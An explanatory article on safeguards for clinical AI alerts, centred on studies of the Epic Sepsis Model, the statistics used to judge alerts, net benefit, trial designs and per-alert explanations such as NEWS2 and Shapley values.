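# Safeguards for clinical AI alerts: outcome validation, explanations and audit logs

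## How clinical prediction alerts work and how they go wrong

A clinical alert is a message about one patient that software sends to a clinician without being asked. It may warn that someone on a ward is deteriorating, or that the drug a doctor is about to prescribe interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The software runs inside the electronic health record, the system where a hospital keeps each patient's measurements, laboratory results, notes and orders. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a survey of US health systems in which more than half use electronic alerts, and nearly all of those have one for sepsis.

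Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Alerts could in principle help clinicians with sepsis, because early treatment saves lives and the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But many sepsis alerts are wrong, as are many alerts of other kinds. The three main proposals for dealing with wrong alerts are to test alerts against what happened to patients, explain each alert to the clinician who receives it, and record every recommendation for later review.

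### From the record to the bedside

The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because researchers have studied it more than most alerts. It comes with the health record software that Epic Systems sells and many US hospitals use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the original version ran at the University of Michigan's hospital. Every 20 minutes, the software used the data then in a patient's record to compute a score between 0 and 100. A hospital committee had set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. In the paper's example, the scores begin 2.1, 1.3, 3.2, 4.0, 13.4, and only the fifth triggers an alert because it is the first above 6.

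Hospitals differ in how they present alerts and how staff respond. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes children's emergency departments where the alert interrupted the nurse's work on the screen and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick team discussion of the patient. Elsewhere, the alert may go to a doctor, who may order antibiotics, or a blood culture and a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen). The doctor may also override the alert by dismissing it or acting against it.

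The score ranks patients by risk, but it is not necessarily a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, did not mean a 60% risk. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks do not match how often the event occurs.

Some alerts are rule-based, meaning they fire when a patient's record meets a condition that people wrote down in advance. For example, the condition might be two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours of each other, which the US Medicare agency uses in judging hospitals' sepsis care. Anyone with the chart can check whether the condition was met.

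With a machine-learned risk score, nobody writes the condition. A program works out from past patients how much each input should count. The original Epic model is a penalized logistic regression, which has the general form

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each x is an input, such as heart rate or a laboratory value, and each b is a weight that the program fits to past cases. The "penalty" pulls the weights towards zero, so that the model does not pick up accidents of the data. Epic's revised version, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model: a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the trees before it left over. It has 66 inputs, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A clinician could in principle work through the logistic regression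 by hand. Nobody is going to do that with the trees.

The newest alert systems use language models, which can process the free text of doctors' and nurses' notes and answer in sentences. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* applied one to early sepsis prediction and tested it on 754 emergency department visits in May and June 2024. The usual measures apply when such a system only produces a score. When it writes advice, there is more to check because any sentence could be wrong.

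### The 2021 Michigan test

By 2021 hundreds of US hospitals were running Epic's original sepsis model, and nobody outside the company had published a test of it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the model's scores for 38,455 adult hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 with which patients developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. The score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 hospitalizations, including 843 of those with sepsis, and stayed below it in the other 1,709 with sepsis.

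| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The 6,128 are false alarms and the 1,709 are misses. The standard measures are ratios of these cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition on whom the alert fired: 843 / 2,552, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition on whom it stayed silent: 29,775 / 35,903, or 83%.
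- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971, or 12%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of silences that were right: 29,775 / 31,484, or 95%.

These percentages match those in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The negative predictive value of 95% is only slightly better than the 93% that software would have achieved by never sending an alert, since about 93% of the hospitalizations involved no sepsis.

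The low positive predictive value has a similar cause. When a condition is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms among the many healthy patients swamps the true alarms among the few sick ones. The relation is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Put in 33%, 83% and Michigan's prevalence of 6.6%, and the result is 12%. Now keep the alert exactly as good and move it to a group in which 18.4% of patients have sepsis, the proportion among the 754 visits of the language-model test. The result rises to about 30%. A positive predictive value therefore means little until one knows how common the condition was where somebody measured it.

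All four ratios also depend on the threshold the hospital sets, unlike the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hospitalization with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation.

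To find out whether the alerts added anything to what the doctors already knew, the team counted the patients with sepsis who triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. There were 183 such patients, or one for about every 38 of the 6,971 alerts. The other 660 true alerts were for patients whom clinicians were treating on time anyway.

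The misses need the same correction, which here favours the model. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients still got timely antibiotics, so most of the misses did not delay treatment. That leaves roughly 680 patients whom neither the alert nor the clinicians caught in time. With the 183 included, the alert picked out about one in five of the patients who most needed it.

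In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that eight patients would be evaluated for each case of sepsis, which matches the table (6,971 / 843 is a little over 8). Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what seems to be the same policy of one alert per patient, and the totals above do not explain the difference. It also gives 109 for a hospital that re-examines the patient at every high score and looks for sepsis within the next four hours. Whether any of these numbers is acceptable depends on how many false alarms a caught case is worth, a tradeoff that statisticians formalize as net benefit.

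### Epic's objection, and what counts as sepsis

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that the journalist Kat Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more cases. A higher one, it said, would have cut false alarms and been better for ward doctors and nurses. It also said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before it switches the model on. Epic counted the 183 patients as a benefit, because in live use the model would probably have found people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. It also told Fierce Healthcare that the model was not secret, since administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula.

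The point about thresholds is partly right, because a hospital does have to choose between false alarms and misses, and different staff can tolerate different mixtures. But Michigan itself had adopted the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it could only have lowered a sensitivity that was already 33%. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUROC, which was the most damaging result in the study. Both sides were describing the same 183 patients. The researchers stressed the burden of finding them, but these were also people whom an alert could have helped, although a retrospective study cannot show how many of them it would have.

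A better explanation of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is that the two sides were predicting different things. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objected that billing practice varies between services and hospitals. He objected more strongly to the timing. He said Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, even though clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said the disagreement was over the definition of sepsis and its onset, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

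Kamran and colleagues later measured how much the timing matters, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then removed every score that came after a clinician first showed suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and sensitivity at the threshold of 6 was 20%.

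The likely reason is that the model's inputs included clinicians' actions, such as antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises and triggers an alert for the sepsis the doctor already suspects. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, an order of this kind came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so this sequence was typical. Such an alert is useless, but it still counts as correct in a table like the one above.

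### Other hospitals and the revised model

Michigan is a single large referral center with very sick patients, but a later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of a very sick patient.

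Epic's revised model addresses some of the criticism. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, they used the threshold at which the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

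| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the original at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the original's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model also kept most of its accuracy (AUROC 0.80 to 0.90) when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, a test the original had failed.

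Performance still varies between hospitals, though. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of its cases. The two sites made up only of large referral centers again had the lowest AUROCs. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because only 1.8% of its encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, against 6.4% in Oregon. Most alerts were still wrong at every site. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

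Dutta and colleagues tested the revised model in a silent trial, in which a model runs on live patients but clinicians do not see its output. They evaluated the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis. Across 198,494 encounters, there were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition, and 2,366 under a version of Medicare's quality measure. The AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. The model ranked patients best under the Medicare-based definition, but the share of alerts that were correct was highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as septic. The choice of definition therefore still matters with a better model, and a vendor and a hospital can quote different figures that are both correct. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the alert caught 82% of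 cases and 11% of alerts were correct.

The choice of what to count as one prediction matters even more. Tuttle and colleagues, in a preprint from the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine near Boston, tested the revised model without local tuning. They first judged each hospitalization by its highest score, as most studies do. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Then they judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On the same patients, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hour-by-hour figure seems closer to what a nurse on shift experiences. When the team also simulated muting, in which the software sends no further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that mattered. Local tuning would probably improve these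 numbers, as the team says.

Researchers at Northwell Health pooled external tests of Epic's models in a meta-analysis and found an AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of those tests were of its first-generation models, and the results from 2026 support this. But by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original sepsis model, and 95 were using the revised one. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the revised model reduces deaths.

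### Kinds of error and the three safeguards

The studies of the Epic model deal almost entirely with false alarms and misses, because those are the errors that a two-by-two table can hold. An alert can do harm in other ways too:

- A false alarm can lead to antibiotics or tests that the patient did not need, and it takes a clinician away from someone else.
- A miss leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, unless staff have come to treat silence as reassurance.
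- The score can be right and the advice wrong. Suppose the software correctly flags sepsis and recommends the standard large volume of fluid, for a patient whose failing heart cannot cope with it.
- The input data can be bad. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the revised model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and at Michigan 30% of the encounters with sepsis fell into that gap. At Mass General Brigham the software assumed that a patient was breathing room air whenever the record had no entry for oxygen, which is a sensible guess and wrong for anyone whose oxygen the nurse has not yet charted.
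- A language model can confabulate, that is, produce fluent output that states something false or unsupported as fact. Many authors call this hallucination. An example would be an alert that warns against penicillin because of an allergy that appears nowhere in the record.

Outcome-based validation means testing an alert against what happened to patients. The weaker form checks whether the alert's predictions were right, as the Michigan team did, and is meant to catch false alarms and misses. The stronger form checks whether using the alert improves outcomes, so it should also expose harmful advice based on a correct score.

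A per-alert explanation is shown with an alert and gives the reasons it fired for that patient. It is meant to help the clinician catch a false alarm, a bad input, advice that doesn't suit the patient or a confabulated claim before acting on the alert. It can't help with a missed case, because there is no alert to explain.

An audit log is a lasting record of what the software recommended, the inputs it used, and what the clinician did. It is meant to catch all these kinds of errors after they happen, especially recurring ones. It can also reveal missed cases if the hospital keeps the scores that stayed below the alert threshold and compares them with later diagnoses.

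Explanations work only if a clinician reads them and is willing to override the software. Clinicians are prone to both alert fatigue, where they pay less attention to alerts because there are many and they are often irrelevant, and automation bias, where they rely too much on an automated suggestion or on the absence of one.

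## The case for proving alerts on patient outcomes

A trial that compares patients treated with and without an alert does not depend on clinicians being attentive or sceptical. If they ignore the alert, or follow it when it is wrong, the harm shows up in the trial's results. This is a major reason some researchers think outcomes should decide whether a hospital uses an alert.

### The comparison with drugs

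Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. As he defines it, the view lets a clinician rely on an opaque AI system once the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine sets for drugs and devices. He attributes it to Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations should not be used to justify relying on an individual output. In the passage Holm quotes, they ask for "thorough and rigorous validation of these systems" in many different populations, "showing that patient and health-care outcomes are improved" and that marginalized groups do not fare worse. Holm himself thinks validation is not enough where doctor and patient have to decide together.

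The main argument compares alerts to treatments that doctors already use although nobody fully understands how they work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews literature that gives acetaminophen, metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery as examples. On this view, if a trial showed that an alert saved lives, it would be inconsistent to reject the alert because nobody can follow its calculations.

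Supporters add that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and the drugs increased deaths. McCoy and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, write that "the primary goals of medicine are pragmatic: to relieve suffering and promote health", and that finding mechanisms comes second.

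Two recent papers put more weight on outcomes than on accuracy. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that a clinical AI system is something done to a patient, because it changes what clinicians do, and that developers should work backwards from the outcome they want to improve. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, says that real-world evidence of better outcomes or decisions will be the most convincing basis for trust.

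One of the critics' two objections to the analogy is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows her own reasons, and can hold back if her patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can also hold back when using an opaque model, by comparing her patient with the people whose data trained it. This seems right, provided the vendor publishes who those people were.

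The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model's accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to the next, as a drug's effect usually does. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that a wrong output can still come with a sensible-looking explanation. This is a good argument against replacing trials with explanations, but it does not show that one trial is enough. The revised Epic model performed differently at each of the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested it, so a trial at one of them would provide only limited evidence about the others.

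Defenders of explanations mostly accept the need for testing. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the choice between thorough evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can have both. Defenders and critics of explanations disagree over whether good trial evidence, without an explanation, is enough for a clinician to act on.

### From old records to a randomized trial

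Models are tested in increasingly expensive steps, and a bad result at any step can end the project before patients are exposed to the model, so nobody proposes a trial for every model that a research group trains.

Developers first measure retrospective accuracy, which is how often the model is right on past records kept out of its training. This catches overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. It reveals little about how the model will perform at other hospitals, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients.

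External validation uses records from a different place, a later period or another kind of clinic. It can reveal that a model depends on one hospital's patients or habits, as the Michigan test of the original Epic model did. But the records may still not represent the patients the model is meant for. Joshi and colleagues give the example of software that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Researchers can only check its results in patients who also had an echocardiogram, the expensive test that settles the diagnosis, and whose doctors therefore already had a reason to order one. The people who most need the software never had an echocardiogram. Fewer of them have the disease, so the positive predictive value among them is likely to be lower than the published one.

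The next step is the silent trial, which can catch faults in the live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. It is not an alert, but the lesson applies to alerts too. On held-out images from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

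The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to between 0.51 and 0.57. The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. A second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the retrained model reached 0.91, is better evidence because the team had found the JPEG fix using the same images it was tested on. Further testing on the old archive would not have revealed the problem, because the archive contained only the old format.

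A silent trial of an alert can also show whether laboratory results arrive too late for the score to use them, and how many alerts a ward would receive each day. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers use the term "silent trial" inconsistently and that no formal guidance exists on how to run one. A vendor's claim that a model has passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of how the trial was run.

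None of these steps can show what clinicians will do with the alert. To find out, someone has to switch it on for some patients and not for others, then compare their outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places a smaller study of how clinicians use the tool before the randomized trial, and continued monitoring after it. The smaller study can reveal a confusing display or a habit of clicking past the message while these are still easy to fix.

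### Why a correct alert may not help

An alert can be right and change nothing because the clinician already knew, as with most of the true alerts in the Michigan test.

Sometimes clinicians cannot prevent the outcome that an alert correctly predicts. Suppose software predicts correctly that a patient with advanced, untreatable cancer will die within days. The prediction might prompt a useful conversation about comfort and the patient's wishes. If the alert summons a rapid response team instead, the team cannot prevent the death.

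An alert can also come too late. A nurse has to notice it and find a doctor, the doctor has to examine the patient, and the drug has to reach the bedside. If this takes two hours, an alert that fires one hour before a patient's organs fail is nearly useless, even if it is accurate. A less accurate model that fired six hours earlier might save more people.

Accuracy statistics miss all three problems because they measure whether sepsis followed the alert, not whether the alert helped the patient. Measuring that would require comparing her outcome with what would have happened without the alert, which no medical record contains. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the evaluation of an alert as a problem of causal inference. Randomization solves this problem for groups of patients. If chance alone decides who gets the alert, a difference in deaths larger than chance would produce must come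 from the alert.

### Weighing false alarms against caught cases

A hospital can do a useful calculation before it pays for a trial. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that good ranking and good calibration cannot establish that a model should be used, since neither takes account of how much harm each kind of error does. They recommend also reporting a measure such as net benefit, which puts caught cases and false alarms on one scale. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula as

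net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

where n is the number of patients and pₜ is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. The last term is the odds at that threshold, and it works as an exchange rate. A hospital that would accept ten false alarms for each true alert has odds of 1 to 10, which is a threshold probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

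With the counts from the Michigan test, that exchange rate gives

843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 1/10 = 0.0219 − 0.0159 = about +0.006

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. The alert is worth as much as one that found six septic patients in every 1,000 hospitalizations and never raised a false alarm. If the hospital would accept only five false alarms per true alert (odds of 1 to 5), the net benefit is about −0.010, which is worse than having no alert. The alert is equivalent to having no alert if the hospital would accept 6,128/843, or about 7.3, false alarms per true alert.

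Instead of using the alert, a hospital could have no alert or treat every patient as if the alert had fired. The same formula covers treating everyone, with all 2,552 septic patients as true positives and the other 35,903 patients as false positives.

| False alarms acceptable per true alert | Threshold probability | Net benefit of the alert | Net benefit of checking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | −0.010 | −0.120 |
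| 7.3 | 12% | 0.000 | −0.062 |
| 10 | 9% | +0.006 | −0.027 |
| 20 | 5% | +0.014 | +0.020 |

Checking everyone becomes better than using the alert once a hospital is willing to tolerate about 17 false alarms per true alert. The original Epic model at a threshold of 6 was therefore the best of the three policies only for a hospital willing to tolerate between roughly 7 and 17.

Clinicians may not agree on a threshold within such a narrow range. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between a more and a less extensive operation. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Those who chose 5% would accept 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, while those who chose 40% would accept only 1.5. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*,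 Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend calculating net benefit over the whole range of reasonable thresholds and choosing a model only if it has the highest net benefit across that range.

Net benefit also counts an alert as a true positive when clinicians are already treating the patient. If only the 183 Michigan patients without timely antibiotics count as true positives, and the 660 whom clinicians were already treating are excluded, net benefit at ten to one falls from +0.006 to about −0.011. The break-even point rises to 33 false alarms for each useful alert.

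The formula has a deeper limitation, which is that it assumes the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues explain this with a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect that is just as bad. The drug is worth taking if

risk × 0.10 > 0.01

so the threshold is a risk of 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold would be 100%, and no prediction, however accurate, could make the drug worth giving. Whoever chooses a threshold for a sepsis alert is making a guess of this kind about how much earlier treatment helps. A hospital can use net benefit to discard an alert that would not be worthwhile even on generous assumptions, but it needs a trial to find out whether the assumptions are true.

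### Randomizing an alert

The simplest design randomizes individual patients. The software scores everyone, and when a patient's score first crosses the threshold, it randomly either shows the clinician the alert or withholds it. Both groups then contain only patients whose scores crossed the threshold, which makes the comparison fair and keeps the trial as small as possible.

When a hospital tests an alert by withholding it for some patients, the same nurses and doctors look after both groups. A doctor who has received twenty sepsis alerts may start to look for sepsis in everyone, including the patients whose alerts are withheld. Those patients then get better care than they would without the software, so the alert seems less useful than it is. Statisticians call this contamination. The comparison group can also get worse care than it would without the software, because staff may take the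 absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is fine, or a response team may be busy with alerted patients when one of the others needs it. The alert then seems more useful than it is. Nobody can tell from the final death rates which effect was larger.

A cluster-randomized trial reduces the problem by randomizing whole wards or hospitals, so that a clinician works either with the alert or without it. Some contamination remains if staff rotate between wards. The price is a much larger trial, because patients on one ward resemble each other and share the same staff, so each additional patient adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

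1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 500 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 6. Chance can also leave a small number of wards badly matched, for example by giving the alert to most of the wards with the sickest patients.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward begins without the alert and switches to it at a time that a random draw determines:

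| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | off | on | on | on |
| Ward B | off | off | on | on |
| Ward C | off | off | off | on |

Hospitals like this arrangement because every ward eventually gets the alert and the technical staff can install it on one ward at a time. But most of the "on" periods come late, so if fewer patients die in period 4 because the winter flu season has ended, a careless analyst will attribute the drop to the alert. Statisticians have to estimate the trend over time and subtract it, relying on periods 2 and 3, when some wards had the alert and others did not. Even so, the design is much better than switching the alert on everywhere at once and comparing this year with last year, because that comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of anything else that changed.

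All these designs also require choosing what to measure. *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, by Genin and Grote, notes the complaint that studies of medical AI often measure surrogates instead of the outcomes that matter to patients. For sepsis alerts, the usual surrogate is a process measure such as time to antibiotics, which a trial can test with far fewer patients than it would need for mortality. The heartbeat drugs show why relying on a surrogate is risky, since they suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths.

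### Cost, delay and changing models

Trials are expensive, as supporters of this view admit, because they need many patients. Suppose that 10% of the patients who trigger an alert die, and that showing the alert would reduce this to 9%. By a rough calculation, a trial that randomizes individual patients would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Michigan's hospital had 6,971 hospitalizations with an alert in a little under a year, so it would need more than three years on its own. Randomizing wards of the size in the example above would raise the number of patients needed to about 160,000. Only a group of hospitals could run such a trial in a reasonable time.

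The model may change before the trial ends. If the vendor updates it halfway through, the result is an average over two different alerts. If the hospitals freeze the old version, they may spend years testing something the vendor no longer sells. But hospitals are slow to upgrade, so results for an old version can still be useful. Many hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after its replacement came out, and they could have used the results of a trial that began in 2021.

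An unchanged model can also go out of date as patients and treatments change. Joshi and colleagues conclude that an unchanged model cannot be guaranteed to keep improving outcomes, and they want hospitals to keep measuring its effect on patients after a successful trial. One advantage they see over drugs is that results come back faster. A hospital knows within weeks whether a patient with sepsis survived, and its software already stores the data.

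Joshi and colleagues suggest ways to get evidence more cheaply. One is off-policy evaluation, in which researchers use past records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had acted as the alert recommends. It works only if the records contain whatever made clinicians treat some patients differently. If doctors gave early antibiotics to the patients who looked worst, and nobody recorded how they looked, early antibiotics will seem more dangerous than they are. Adaptive trials, in which researchers adjust the design as results accumulate, avoid that problem, but Joshi and colleagues concede that even these may not keep pace with the technology.

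A hospital that waits for a trial before using an alert is also deciding that its current patients will go without it. According to Blackman and Veerapen, about half of the recommendations in clinical practice guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors follow them anyway. Medicine therefore only partly follows its rule of accepting treatments once trials show benefit. The case for requiring trial evidence is strongest for alerts that interrupt staff thousands of times a year or prompt risky treatment, because an unnoticed failure in one of these would harm the most people.

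## The case for explaining each alert

A trial can show that an alert helps patients on average, but a clinician has to decide what to do for a particular patient. Suppose a nurse gets a sepsis alert for a man whose record gives his lactate as 18, which would be dangerously high. If the alert contains only a risk score, she has to search his chart for whatever raised it. If it also shows that the score rests mostly on the lactate, she can check that one result, and may find that the laboratory reported 1.8 and somebody mistyped it. She could not have learned this from trial evidence, which is the same for every patient who triggers the alert.

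### What an average leaves out

In the Michigan test of the original Epic model, 12% of alerts were right. That figure covers both alerts based on a typing error and alerts for patients whose kidneys and circulation are failing. Defenders of explanations want clinicians to know the reasons for each alert so that they can tell such alerts apart and respond to them differently.

The doctor may also know something the model has no input for. A convulsive seizure raises lactate for an hour or two, so a doctor who saw the patient have one will give little weight to a high value. A model with no input for seizures will still count that value towards sepsis.

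Explanations could also help nurses spot redundant alerts, such as those the original Epic model sent about sepsis that doctors were already treating. If such an alert had listed a recent antibiotic order among its main reasons, a nurse could have seen at once that it contained nothing new.

The gain may be smaller than these examples suggest. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are right, 20 of the 100 are based on a bad value, and one of those 20 patients has sepsis anyway. If staff dismiss all 20 because of the explanations, they avoid 20 examinations but miss one case. Of the remaining 80 alerts, 11 are right, or 14%, up from 12%. Many false alarms contain no visible error, because the patient does have a fever and a fast pulse, but not from sepsis.

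Explanations can also persuade a clinician to act. An alert may be based on a laboratory result that arrived ten minutes ago and that the doctor hasn't seen. If the alert shows only a number, a doctor who thinks the patient looks well can't tell whether it is based on information she lacks.

Supporters of validation can answer that the case for explanations is itself a claim about outcomes, which a trial could test by comparing the same alert with and without its explanation. Researchers have run experiments on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, and defenders of explanations have no good reason to object to such tests. But even after a successful trial, the nurse would still have to decide what to do for each patient. The result might justify examining every patient who triggers the alert, but not treating them all for sepsis when most do not have it.

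### How software produces an explanation

The simplest method is to use a score that people can add up themselves. Many British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians designed to detect deteriorating patients. Staff give points for seven measurements, and a total of 7 or more calls for an emergency response. Here is a made-up patient:

| Measurement | Value | Points |
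|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 26 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 7 |

The table explains the alert by showing the whole calculation. If the nurse counts the breaths again and gets 16, the 3 points for breathing rate are removed and the total falls to 4, which no longer calls for an emergency response.

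Most machine-learned models have no such table, so developers calculate something like it afterwards. This is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs that raised or lowered it. A common version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. The idea is to give the model its inputs one at a time and record how much the prediction changes at each step. The change depends on which inputs the model already has, so the method averages over every possible order. The share of input i is

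φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that does not include i, and v(S) is the prediction from the inputs in S alone. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Take a model with two inputs, lactate and heart rate. Its baseline risk, with neither input, is 5%. A patient's lactate alone gives 15%, his heart rate alone gives 10%, and both together give 30%. There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

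| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Heart rate first | 10 + 20 = 30, so 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

Lactate receives 15 percentage points and heart rate receives 10. Together they account for the 25-point difference between the baseline of 5% and the prediction of 30%.

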